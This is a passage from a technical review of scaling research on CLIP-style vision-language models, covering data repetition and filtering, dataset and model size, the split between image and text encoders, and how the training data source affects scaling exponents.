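In all three cells with an asterisk, the run with the larger batch did better, whichever dataset it used. In the other six, the larger dataset has no advantage at 3 billion samples seen, and if anything a slight disadvantage. At 13 billion it makes no difference to L/14's accuracy, and at 34 billion it adds 1.2 or 1.3 points.

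Seven passes over LAION-400M were therefore as good as one pass over mostly new data, and for L/14 even 32 passes were as good as six. Repeated data only becomes worse than new data somewhere between 32 and 84 passes. The bottleneck Cherti and colleagues describe reflects the same pattern, since extra pairs don't help until the model has learned most of what it can from the ones it has.

But after 38 passes over LAION-80M, L/14 scored 61.1%, 7.8 points below its score with the same number of samples from LAION-2B. So a rule such as "CLIP's training data can be repeated about thirty times with little loss" fails badly when the dataset is five times smaller. The team did not run a control to check that LAION-80M is representative of the larger sets, but an unlucky sample seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports the same dependence on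 dataset size in a theoretical analysis of linear regression and in experiments with language models.

### A formula for repeated data

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, proposed a scaling law that distinguishes new samples from repeated ones, which ordinary scaling laws count alike. They wanted to work out how strictly to filter web data. A strict filter keeps only the best image-text pairs, which leaves fewer of them, so a long training run has to repeat them more often.

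Their starting point is the power law with a floor, but with the number of samples seen, n, in place of compute. They call its exponent, u, the utility of the data (in the paper it is b, with a minus sign). Differentiating shows what it means: when n grows by 1%, the part of the error above the floor shrinks by about u%. Goyal and colleagues assume that this holds at every moment of training, but that u halves each time the model has gone through the data another τ times. On pass k the utility is

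$$u_k = u_1\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}$$

Multiplying together the reductions from each pass gives the error after K passes:

$$E_K = A\,n_1^{-u_1}\prod_{j=2}^{K}\left(\frac{n_j}{n_{j-1}}\right)^{-u_j} + E_\infty$$

where $n_j$ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j and A is a constant. Two things make later passes less valuable. The second pass doubles the number of samples seen and the tenth raises it by only 11%, which would slow progress even with new data. The decline in utility comes on top of that.

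To estimate the constants, they took a pool of 128 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data, and ranked the pairs with T-MARS, which masks any text in the image and then uses CLIP to score how well the image and caption match. They split the top 40% into four groups of 12.8 million and trained a B/32 model on each for up to ten passes. The utility of new data fell from 0.18 in the best group to 0.10 in the worst. After four passes, though, another pass over the best group helped less than a first pass over the worst.

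When a model trains on p groups of equal size together, the law averages their utilities and multiplies the half-lives by p. The argument for longer half-lives is specific to contrastive training. N pairs allow about N² comparisons of an image with a caption, but one pass with batches of B pairs makes only N × B of them, so doubling N doubles the number of passes needed to make every comparison once. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the batches of 4,096 used in these experiments, the model would need over 3,000 passes to make every comparison among 12.8 million pairs, yet the data lost much of its value within ten. There is also some separate evidence for multiplying by p, since the team tried other powers of p and the first power fitted best.

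An example with partly invented numbers shows why the best filter depends on the length of training. Suppose that the best group (utility 0.18) and the worst (0.10) both have a half-life of four passes. The best group's utility is 0.107 on the fourth pass and 0.090 on the fifth, so it drops below the worst group's initial utility at about the point Goyal and colleagues found. A mixture of the two groups starts at 0.14 and has a half-life of eight passes. Suppose also that training on either the best group or the mixture gives 80% error after the first 1.28 million samples, and that error has no floor.

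| Samples seen | Error, best group only | Error, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 52.9% | 58.0% |
| 128 million | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| 256 million | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| 384 million | 40.7% | 40.4% |
| 640 million | 40.7% | 39.8% |

From 1.28 to 12.8 million samples, during the best group's first pass, training on that group multiplies the error by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66, and training on the mixture multiplies it by 10^(−0.14), or 0.72. By 128 million samples, the best group is on its tenth pass and further repetition barely reduces the error, while the mixture is on its fifth. The mixture's error falls below the best group's at a little over 300 million samples.

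In the experiments, too, the best share of data to keep grew with the number of samples seen. On the 128-million-pair pool, keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20% from there to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The team also imitated the LAION filter, which kept about a tenth of the pool. With 128 million samples seen, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points over no filtering. Beyond 450 million samples, or about 35 passes over the filtered data, no filtering gave better results.

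Goyal and colleagues expect the reversal to come much later for larger pools, and LAION-400M is about thirty times larger than the filtered pool in this experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that LAION-400M is worse than unfiltered data after 35 passes. They also say they don't know whether constants measured on a pool of this size hold for one a hundred times larger, and they tested only one batch size. These are serious limitations for anyone who wants to use the formula to plan a large run.

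The test on mixtures is the most persuasive part of the paper, because the team predicted the mixtures' curves from the separate groups without training on the mixtures first. But the predictions were not entirely independent of the mixture results. Many sets of constants fit the separate groups about equally well, and the team switched to an exhaustive grid search partly because their earlier methods gave constants that predicted the mixtures badly.

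They also applied the law to two architectures from the B/32, B/16 and L/14 models in the 2022 grid, and found that it closely matched the models' errors on all three datasets. They contrast this with the original line, which had large errors for models trained on little data. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Cherti and colleagues used no LAION-80M run to fit their line. It is convincing evidence that a law needs a term for repetition to cover all the runs, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the runs already existed.

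### From one billion pairs to one hundred billion

The public datasets are too small to show what happens when a very long run never repeats a pair. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), using a private set of 100 billion image-text pairs and random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained SigLIP models, which differ from CLIP mainly in their loss, which treats each image-caption combination as a separate match-or-mismatch classification. Every model saw 100 billion samples, so it made 1, 10 or 100 passes over its data.

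The table gives error rates in percent for the largest model, an H/14. The first four rows are zero-shot tests. The next two test how well a classifier can tell where a photograph was taken after learning from ten labelled examples per class.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Landmarks around the world | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
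| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Location, from household photos (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Country, from photos of objects (GeoDE) | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |

Repeating a billion pairs a hundred times lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points compared with using new data throughout, and repeating ten billion pairs ten times lowered it by 0.7. The smaller models lost less from the hundred passes, 2.7 points for L/16 and 2.2 for B/16.

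Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on common Western-centric benchmarks tends to saturate at this scale. They compared the 10-billion and 100-billion runs on a group of these benchmarks, including ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and retrieval, using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences lean consistently in one direction. The p-value was 0.9, which gives no sign of a general improvement. Across the three model sizes, 26 of the 45 comparisons favour the larger dataset, only slightly more than half.

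On ImageNet alone, all three models did better with 100 billion pairs, by 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7 points. All three also did better when they learned ImageNet's classes from ten examples each. These gains are small but consistent, and a test that pools ImageNet with fourteen other measurements could easily miss them. On CIFAR-100, however, error rose for two of the three models, by 1.6 points for H/14. With only one run per setting, it is unclear whether the data caused this increase or it was noise.

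The cultural and geographic tests improved much more consistently, in 16 of 18 comparisons (p = 0.002). Most of the gain was in identifying where a picture was taken. L/16's accuracy on Dollar Street locations rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it trained on 100 billion pairs instead of making ten passes over 10 billion. Accuracy at recognising household objects in the same collection rose by only 1.2 points for H/14 and fell slightly for L/16. Rare data seems to produce large gains only on tests that depend on it.

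Results by language fit this explanation. On retrieval with captions in 36 languages, H/14's average error for seven languages with little web text, such as Telugu and Swahili, fell from 73.7% to 70.9% when going from 10 to 100 billion pairs. For the other languages, it fell from 43.1% to 41.8%. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the dataset, so a random subset of a billion pairs contains about 360,000 Telugu pairs. Sampling each of the seven languages often enough to make up 1% of training improved their results further but made results for the other languages slightly worse.

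Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs narrowed the gap in accuracy between world regions for all three models. But with either amount of data, models of all sizes attached the label "Male" rather than "Female" to a random ImageNet picture about 85% of the time.

Wang and colleagues measured each model at nine points between 3 and 100 billion samples seen and fitted a power law with a floor. The constants for H/14 are below.

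| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exponent | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet limit | 26.7% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 exponent | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 limit | 20.6% | 18.0% | 17.6% |

These exponents, like the one in the 2025 curve for CLIP, apply only to the error above the limit, so they aren't comparable with the 0.093 for L/14 on LAION-2B. H/14 with 100 billion pairs has 24.9% error on ImageNet, 1.6 points above its limit. With an exponent of 0.52, a second 100 billion samples would remove 30% of that gap, or about half a point. A plain power law with exponent 0.093 would predict a drop of 1.5 points, so at this end of the curve the choice of formula matters more than the exact exponent.

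The exponents also do not show which dataset is better. The exponent is higher for 10 billion pairs than for 100 billion, but the limit is worse, and a change in one constant can offset a change in the other in the fit. The team tested the exponents and limits together and found no significant difference between the two datasets on the Western-centric benchmarks (p = 0.09).

After 100 passes over a billion pairs, H/14's ImageNet error was still 2.9 points above its fitted limit, which implies that further passes would have helped. L/16 was only 0.5 points above its limit on the same data, and B/32 had stopped improving on LAION-80M by 160 passes. Each limit applies to one model on one dataset, so it doesn't show how low a larger model's error could go.

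Repeating data also did less harm in one practical use than ImageNet scores suggested. The team put their L/16 encoders into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images in text, and trained it on some 40 tasks. They kept the encoder frozen in one version and trained it further in another. With encoders trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion unique pairs, the average scores were 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3 in one version and 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 in the other. The encoder that had seen each pair a hundred times did about as well as the one that had seen each pair once, even though it was 2.7 points worse on ImageNet. The lower scores at 10 billion pairs suggest noise of around a point, which could hide a small gain from more unique pairs but not a large one.

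The team deliberately used raw data for these results. Only about a third of it is in English, and they filtered out little beyond harmful and personal content. They also dropped half of the tokens during training to save compute. For these reasons, their H/14 reached only 75.1% on ImageNet after 100 billion samples, while the OpenCLIP H/14 reached 78.0% after 34 billion.

They also compared CLIP-filtered and unfiltered sets of 5 billion English pairs each. The filtered set led on ImageNet by 3.5 points after 1 billion samples, by 1.4 to 1.8 points between 5 and 20 billion, and by 0.4 points after 30 billion. Goyal and colleagues' explanation for such a decline, that the filtered data runs out first, cannot apply here, because neither model made more than six passes over its data. Filtering may have sped up early learning more than it gave a lasting advantage, though the drop from 1.8 to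 0.4 points rests on a single pair of measurements. On the cultural tests, the filtered set scored lower throughout, by 5.5 points at the end.

### Repetition in newer image studies

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) trained a long-caption variant of CLIP for 1 to 10 passes over its data. Going from one pass to three improved retrieval on one long-caption test by 2.9 points. Going from seven to ten improved long-caption retrieval by about 0.2 points and began to harm retrieval with short captions. Because every extra pass also meant more training, this experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of training longer on one type of caption.

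*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan et al., 2026) held the length of training fixed. Its models learn from images without captions, by training a student network to match a teacher network's output for different views of the same picture. On a collection of 51 million satellite images, training on a random 1.5% of the images, repeated about 260 times, gave 92.2% average accuracy on satellite tasks, while training on the full collection, repeated about four times, gave 89.1%. Both figures come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture like the most similar labelled ones. With a trained linear classifier, the smaller set's advantage shrank from 3.1 points to 0.8.

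A law in which repeated data only loses value cannot produce that result. In Goyal and colleagues' formula, a random subset starts with the same utility as the full pool but has a shorter half-life, so the formula never predicts that the subset will do better. Barseghyan and colleagues added a term that combines the number of different images with the number of repeats, which improved forecasts of longer runs on three of their seven datasets. They chose satellite images partly because many show the same places, so extra images may add little new information.

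ImageNet's own training images, which are far more varied, showed the opposite pattern. Halving the set raised accuracy by 0.9 points in a short run of 20 million image presentations and lowered it by 4.6 points in runs of 100 and 400 million. Of the seven collections, YFCC15M is the closest to CLIP's training data because it consists of photographs OpenAI selected from a larger public set. With 400 million presentations, repeating a random quarter of YFCC15M about 108 times gave accuracy within half a point of repeating the whole set 27 times.

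## How much does model size matter, and does its division between image and text encoder?

In the 2022 grid, larger models beat smaller ones on ImageNet whenever the data and number of samples seen were the same. Cherti and colleagues' longest runs, with 34 billion samples seen from LAION-2B, cover the widest range of model sizes. The scores below are zero-shot percentages.

| Model | Parameters | GMAC per sample | ImageNet | Five shifted ImageNets | CIFAR-100 | MS-COCO images, Recall@5 |
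|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 151 million | 7.4 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| B/16 | 150 million | 20.6 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 76.8 | 67.7 |
| L/14 | 428 million | 87.7 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 71.1 |
| H/14 | 986 million | 191.0 | 78.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 73.4 |

From B/32 to H/14, compute per sample rises 26-fold and ImageNet error falls from 33.5% to 22.0%, which gives a scaling exponent of 0.13. The exponents for the three individual steps between models are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15, and noise between runs could explain the differences. L/14's exponent for longer training on the same data was 0.093. In this part of the grid, doubling the compute per sample cut the error by about 9%, and doubling the samples cut it by about 6%.

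B/16's 3.7-point advantage over B/32 comes from its smaller patches, not from extra parameters. The table can't show which encoder matters, because the text encoder grows along with the image encoder, from 12 layers of width 512 in the B models to 24 layers of width 1,024 in H/14.

### Why larger models fall behind when samples are few

Larger models lose their advantage in short runs. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024) kept the text encoder fixed and varied the image encoder from Ti/16, smaller than any in the 2022 grid, to L/16. The models were trained on subsets of 10 million to 3.4 billion English pairs from WebLI, a private Google dataset. After one pass over fewer than 100 million pairs, L/16 was the worst of the Vision Transformers. With more samples, the larger encoders moved ahead. The 2022 grid shows no such reversal because its shortest runs, at 3 billion samples,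 are well past that point.

The training settings may explain some of L/16's poor performance. Li and colleagues used one learning rate for all models and batches of about 16,000 pairs, so a run of 10 million samples updated the weights only about 600 times. Nezhurina and colleagues found that short runs need much smaller batches.

But too few updates can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, every model saw 3.4 billion samples regardless of dataset size, and L/16 still had the worst linear-probe accuracy on the small datasets because they had too few different images. Ti/16's probe accuracy stopped improving once the dataset exceeded 25 million pairs, while L/16's kept improving up to about 400 million.

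At equal compute, a larger model is also at a disadvantage because it sees fewer samples. L/14 needs twelve times as much compute per sample as B/32, so it sees a twelfth as many samples on the same budget. In the 2025 study by Nezhurina and colleagues, each model size was best over a limited range of compute. Among the CLIP runs they list as having the lowest error for their compute, all the encoders are S or M, the two smallest sizes, up to about 6 × 10⁹ GFLOPs, and L or larger from about 3 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs upwards.

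### Larger encoders and shorter inputs

Compute per sample also depends on how much of each image and caption the model processes. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) found that larger encoders can train on shorter inputs for the same loss of accuracy. "Inverse scaling" often means that larger models do worse, but here it refers to this inverse relation between encoder size and input length.

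One study trained S/16, B/16 and L/16 models on about 2.6 billion samples from LAION-400M, then briefly trained them at full resolution. Shrinking the images in the main stage from 224 to 64 pixels across reduced the input from 197 tokens (196 patches and one summary token) to 17. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.2 points for S/16, 4.3 for B/16 and 3.0 for L/16. L/16 with 17 tokens still scored 2.5 points higher than B/16 with 197, and trained 1.7 times faster.

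The method of shortening matters too. To keep the loss within 2 points, B/16 needed 99 image tokens when the team deleted patches at random but only 37 when they shrank the image. Larger models also tolerated shorter captions better, though the effect was weaker than for images. When the team kept only four tokens (words or word pieces), choosing nouns first, S/16 lost 3.4 points and L/16 lost 2.0. On retrieval, however, larger models coped no better than small ones with captions of eight tokens or fewer, presumably because matching a caption to a particular image requires the missing details.

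The 2025 study supports the trade-off, though it had a different purpose. Three of its lowest-error runs used L/32, a large encoder that divides the image into only 49 patches. None of the lowest-error runs used a standard B/16 or B/14, which need about as much compute per sample as L/32 but process more patches with a smaller network.

At larger scale, Li, Wang and Xie trained an H/14 model on LAION-2B with 84-pixel images and eight-token captions for 12.8 billion samples, then briefly at full resolution. It scored 77.9% on ImageNet with about a fifteenth of the compute of the OpenCLIP H/14, which scored 78.0%. The power law fitted to the 2022 runs gives about 70% at that compute. A compute curve therefore describes a particular training recipe, and a better recipe can raise accuracy by more than a tenfold increase in compute would.

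Their best model, a G/14, reached 83.0% with about 1/33 of the compute of OpenCLIP's G/14, which had scored 80.1%. The training data also differed, with the new model trained on DataComp and the old one on LAION-2B. With the same recipe, H/14 scored 79.1% on LAION-2B and 81.8% on DataComp, so changing the data added 2.7 points, while moving from H/14 to G/14 added only 1.2.

### Dividing a budget between size and samples

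A fixed compute budget allows either a large model and a short run or a small model and a long one. Nezhurina and colleagues estimated the best compromise with a method from research on language models. For each level of compute, they found the run with the lowest ImageNet error and noted how many samples it had seen. They then fitted a power law through these points:

$$D_{opt} = D_0\,C^{a}$$

where C is the compute and $D_{opt}$ the best number of samples. The table gives their estimates for 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs, which is the cost of training a CLIP L/14 on 12.8 billion samples. Dividing the budget by the samples gives the last column.

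| | Best number of samples (95% interval) | Implied GFLOPs per sample |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.0 billion (19.1 to 27.5) | 93 |
| MaMMUT | 12.3 billion (10.9 to 13.9) | 174 |

CLIP's L/14 needs 169 GFLOPs per sample. By this estimate, L/14 is usually trained on too few samples, and the same total compute would be better used to train a smaller model, with a little over half the GFLOPs per sample, on almost twice as many samples. For MaMMUT, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images, L/14 is close to the best size.

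A second pair of estimates, for a budget 21% larger, gives the exponent a as about 0.72 for CLIP and 0.75 for MaMMUT. With ten times the compute, CLIP should therefore see 5.3 times as many samples and use 1.9 times as much compute on each.

These estimates extend well beyond the measurements. The longest runs used 3.07 billion samples, which is optimal at about 1.3 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs according to CLIP's fitted line. Above that budget, the line puts the optimum beyond the length of any run. The estimate of 23 billion samples is therefore an extrapolation over a 16-fold range of compute, and its interval of 19 to 28 billion probably understates the uncertainty. The estimate also assumes fresh data, but 23 billion samples would take 16 passes over DataComp-1.4B.

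A second curve, fitted to error against samples seen, provides a check on the compute curve. For CLIP, it predicts 79.4% accuracy at 23 billion samples, close to the compute curve's 79.6% for the same budget. For MaMMUT, the two predictions are 79.8% and 81.6%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap, so at least one of the curves must be wrong at this scale.

An imperfect choice of model size may reduce accuracy only slightly. Three LAION-2B runs in the 2022 grid used almost the same compute, about 2.6 × 10¹¹ GMAC. L/14 with 3 billion samples scored 68.9%, B/16 with 13 billion scored 68.1% and B/32 with 34 billion scored 66.5%. On the 2025 line, the optimum for this budget is about 8 billion samples, which falls between the two best runs. Those two runs differed fourfold in samples but by less than a point in accuracy. Repeated data probably explains part of B/32's lower score.

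### What a simplified theory derives

*Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) derives allocation rules mathematically for a much simpler learner. Each training pair consists of two noisy copies of a hidden signal z, x = z + noise and y = z + different noise, where the signal and both noise terms are Gaussian. A fixed linear map compresses each copy to M numbers. The learner scores a match as $\tilde{x}^\top A\,\tilde{y}$, where the tildes mark the compressed copies and A is an M by M matrix. It learns A by L steps of gradient descent, each using all N training pairs, so the compute is roughly L × N × M².

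The error above the irreducible level has three main parts. The first is signal lost to compression, which shrinks as M grows. The second is signal left unlearned by stopping early, which shrinks with more steps. The third is random noise fitted from the sample, which grows with more steps and shrinks only with more training pairs. In ordinary regression, this noise depends on how many directions in the data the learner has begun to fit. In contrastive learning, it depends on the number of pairs of directions, one from each copy, which is larger.

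How to balance the parts depends on how quickly the signal and the noise weaken from one direction to the next. If the noise in direction i has variance proportional to $i^{-b}$, with b above 1, and the signal doesn't fade too much faster, the best allocation is

$$L \propto C^{\,2b/(4b+3)},\qquad N \propto C^{\,(2b+1)/(4b+3)},\qquad M \propto C^{\,1/(4b+3)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For b = 1.5, ten times the compute should go into 2.8 times as many pairs, 2.2 times as many steps and a representation 1.3 times as wide. If the signal fades faster, sampling noise becomes the bottleneck and a larger share should go to new pairs.

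In both cases, the number of entries in A should grow more slowly than C^0.29, with the rest of the compute going to examples processed (N × L). In the 2025 estimates, compute per sample grows as C^0.28 for CLIP and C^0.25 for MaMMUT. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because the theory allows any exponent below its limit and assumes each training step uses the whole dataset, while CLIP trains on batches.

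Chen and colleagues call the model idealized and tested it only on synthetic data. In those tests, error from compression fell with an exponent of 2.01 (predicted 2.00), and error from incomplete training fell with an exponent of 0.86 (predicted 0.91). Both copies pass through the same linear map, so the theory doesn't cover how to divide capacity between an image encoder and a text encoder.

### Where MaMMUT overtakes CLIP

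CLIP is more accurate than MaMMUT at small compute budgets and less accurate at large ones. Nezhurina and colleagues place the crossover between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs in one passage and above 10¹¹ in another. Their fitted curves for DataComp-1.4B cross very close to 10¹¹ GFLOPs, where both models have about 29.5% error on ImageNet. On these curves, CLIP leads by 2.7 points at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, and MaMMUT leads by 1.6 points at 10¹². For segmentation after fine-tuning, the crossover is much lower, at about 10⁹ GFLOPs.

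The extra compute needed for captioning probably explains part of this. MaMMUT runs its text network twice for each pair, once to match the caption to the image and once to generate it, and adds connections from the image to the text. With the smallest encoder, S/32, this raises compute per sample from 5.5 to 13.9 GFLOPs, so MaMMUT trains on 60% fewer samples for the same total compute. With L/14, the image encoder uses most of the compute, so the increase is only 20%.

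In runs of 3.07 billion samples, MaMMUT led CLIP by 1.8 points with L/14 and by 1.0 with H/14. MaMMUT's extra compute alone would have given CLIP about half a point in each case, so captioning seems to help at this scale. It is less clear whether the lead grows at larger scales, because the two exponents are almost the same (0.227 and 0.233) and the forecast of a growing lead depends mainly on MaMMUT's lower fitted floor (7.6% against 11.1%). In the fits with a constant learning rate, MaMMUT has the higher floor, and the curves cross a second time near 10¹³ GFLOPs, after which CLIP is ahead again. The evidence for MaMMUT is therefore good only up to about 10¹² GFLOPs, the limit of the runs.

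### Dividing capacity between the two encoders

All these studies treat model size as one quantity. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Samir Char and two colleagues varied the image and text encoders independently. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on two public datasets, CC3M and CC12M. Their copy of CC3M held 2.9 million image-text pairs, which the models went through 40 times, and their copy of CC12M held 10.9 million, which the models went through 35 times.

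For most image encoders, average accuracy on 30 zero-shot tasks rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. On CC12M, the best text encoder had fewer than 40 million parameters for every image encoder except the largest, which did best with the largest text encoder. The standard B/16 pair, with 86 million parameters for images and 63 million for text, averaged 37.7%. A pair with 50 million for images and 18 million for text averaged 37.9%, with 55% fewer parameters and 48% less compute.

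A larger text encoder can lower accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. In the mildest case, repeated with three random seeds, an 86-million-parameter image encoder averaged 38.4% with a 37-million-parameter text encoder and 37.6% with a 145-million-parameter one. The smaller text encoder did better with every seed.

Char's team then tried to predict the 30 CC12M averages from encoder sizes. A straight line in the logarithm of total parameters had an adjusted R² of 0.31, meaning that it explained about a third of the variation. The best formula was

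$$\text{accuracy} = (p+q\log_{10} I)\,(1-e^{-kT})\,e^{-c\,(r-r_0)^2}$$

where I and T are the parameters of the image and text encoders in millions, r is the base-10 logarithm of I/T, and the other letters are fitted constants. The image encoder sets a ceiling, which the model approaches as the text encoder grows. The last factor lowers the prediction when the ratio of the sizes departs from its best value, which the fit puts at 2.1 image parameters per text parameter (95% interval 1.3 to 3.4).

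This formula predicts each pair from a fit to the other 29 with an R² of 0.95, while the total-parameter line scores 0.24 on the same test. Without the mismatch factor, the formula still scores 0.83. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving the encoders different roles, and the rest from penalising a bad ratio.

The weak result for total parameters also depends on which pairs were in the grid. Five of the 30 used a one-layer text encoder with 3 million parameters, which performed badly with every image encoder. Model builders usually enlarge both encoders together. The image-to-text parameter ratios for OpenCLIP's B/16, L/14 and H/14 are about 1.4, 2.5 and 1.8, all inside the interval, so a single size variable can work much better for models like these than it did across the grid, where R² was 0.24.

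### Why a larger text encoder can hurt

Larger text encoders always lowered the training loss on CC12M, yet the models transferred worse to the benchmarks. Char's team calls this overfitting, though overfitted models usually also do worse on unseen data from the same source. Here, models with the oversized text encoder were better at matching images and captions in 24,576 pairs held out from CC12M, so they had improved at CC12M's kind of caption.

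Stronger regularisation of the text encoder alone removed the harm. The default weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, was 0.5 for both encoders. The team tested other settings on the 86-million-parameter image encoder with the 145-million-parameter text encoder.

| Weight decay raised to 1.0 for | Change in average zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| text encoder only | +2.3 points |
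| image encoder only | −0.7 points |
| both | about +1.5 points |

With the first setting, the pair reached 39.3%, higher than this image encoder had reached with any text encoder under the default. The same change raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points for all four image encoders that the largest text encoder had harmed. With small text encoders, it helped less or lowered accuracy. Training collapsed at a strength of 1.5.

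A larger text encoder did not reduce linear-probe accuracy, and often raised it, even though a probe uses only the image encoder. This may be because larger text encoders spread the image vectors more evenly, which makes classes easier to separate. They also left matching images and captions further apart, which is a drawback for zero-shot classification because it requires matching pairs to be close as well as classes to be separable. A probe requires only separable classes.

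### From 12 million pairs to billions

The harm from large text encoders may shrink with more data, and Char's team says it could disappear. LAION-2B has about 200 times as many pairs as CC12M, and the longest runs on it make 15 passes instead of 35. Both differences make overfitting less likely. The team expects the best text encoder size to grow slowly as data becomes more plentiful and captions cleaner.

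One run from the 2025 study by Nezhurina and colleagues is consistent with this. It used a B/16 variant with a wider text encoder of roughly 120 million parameters, more than its image encoder has. Trained on 640 million samples of DataComp-1.4B, less than one pass, it is among the runs with the lowest error for their compute. On CC12M, a text encoder only slightly larger had harmed an image encoder of the same size. The run is weak evidence because the variant also had a wider shared vector space, and the study did not examine the division of parameters systematically.

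The finding that the image encoder contributes more once the text encoder is adequate seems more likely to hold at scale. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, larger image encoders kept their advantage at 3.4 billion samples with a text encoder of fixed size. EVA-CLIP-18B is the most extreme case, with 17.5 billion parameters for images and 695 million for text, a ratio of 25 to 1. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* describes EVA-CLIP-18B's performance as remarkable, though such a ratio would be a severe mismatch under the formula fitted to CC12M. Testing whether a larger text encoder would have made it better or worse would require a grid of models like the one on CC12M, trained on billions of pairs.

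## Does the data source change the rate of improvement, or only the level?

A better training set can lower error in two ways. In the power law $E = b\,C^{-a}$, where E is error and C is compute, it can reduce b, which cuts error by the same percentage at every level of compute and moves the line down on a log-log plot. Or it can raise a, which makes the line steeper, so the advantage grows with compute. An exponent measured on one dataset applies to another only if switching datasets leaves a unchanged.

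Cherti and colleagues found different exponents when they compared their LAION models with the models OpenAI had trained on WIT-400M.

| Zero-shot test | Exponent, WIT-400M | Exponent, LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Shifted ImageNet sets (average) | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | 0.10 | 0.19 |

WIT has larger scaling exponents on classification, while LAION has larger ones on retrieval. Doubling compute would cut ImageNet error by 10.5% with WIT and 7.3% with LAION, and MS-COCO error by 3.4% with WIT and 5.4% with LAION.

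### Matching the runs

The WIT and LAION lines summarise different kinds of runs. The WIT line is based on three models, B/32, B/16 and L/14, which all saw 12.8 billion samples, so only model size varies along it. The LAION line also includes longer training, which flattens it because training longer has a lower exponent than increasing model size (0.093 compared with 0.13 on LAION-2B).

A fairer comparison uses the same three models with 13 billion samples seen on each dataset. Compute per sample rises 11.9-fold from B/32 to L/14. On WIT, ImageNet error falls from 36.65% to 24.46%, a factor of 1.50, so the exponent is ln 1.50 / ln 11.9, or 0.16.

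| Dataset | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | Exponent, B/32 to L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-400M | 63.35 | 68.33 | 75.54 | 0.164 |
| LAION-400M | 63.23 | 67.00 | 73.06 | 0.126 |
| LAION-2B | 62.53 | 68.13 | 73.10 | 0.134 |

The gap between the sources shrinks from about 0.05 to 0.04. WIT-400M and LAION-400M are the closest match, since they have about the same number of pairs and the models made 32 passes over each. Models trained on the two datasets score the same at B/32, but those trained on WIT score 1.3 points higher at B/16 and 2.5 points higher at L/14. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gap between the two datasets' exponents is more than four times its standard deviation.

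The pattern is the same at the other training lengths. The exponent from B/32 to L/14 stays between 0.12 and 0.14 on LAION-400M and LAION-2B at 3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen. On LAION-80M it is only 0.08 to 0.09, so too little data also slows improvement.

Matching the runs by number of samples seen barely changes the retrieval exponents. With 13 billion samples of LAION-400M, the exponent from B/32 to L/14 is 0.08 on MS-COCO and 0.20 on Flickr30K, close to the published values. WIT's retrieval lines already hold the number of samples fixed. At L/14, Recall@5 for image retrieval on MS-COCO is 61.1% for the WIT model and 68.4% for the LAION-400M model.

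Three OpenAI models are few for fitting a trend line, so Cherti and colleagues added OpenAI's ResNets to the plot. They saw the same pattern, with faster improvement on ImageNet and slower improvement on retrieval than the LAION models. Nezhurina and colleagues later replaced the LAION results with their own denser measurements on Re-LAION-1.4B, a safety-cleaned version of LAION-2B. The WIT models again had the better trend on classification and the worse one on retrieval, which makes it unlikely that heavy repetition in the 2022 runs produced the difference. But the new comparison uses the same three WIT models, so anything peculiar to them would affect both studies.

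### Did the filters cause the difference?

Cherti and colleagues suspected that the difference in scaling came from how each dataset was put together. OpenAI's search queries may have brought WIT closer to ImageNet. The queries, as Radford and colleagues described them, included the entries of WordNet, the database of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. LAION's filter selected pairs by image-text similarity, which retrieval also uses to rank results, so it might have favoured retrieval. The team proposed testing this by changing the filter, for example to the stronger L/14 model.

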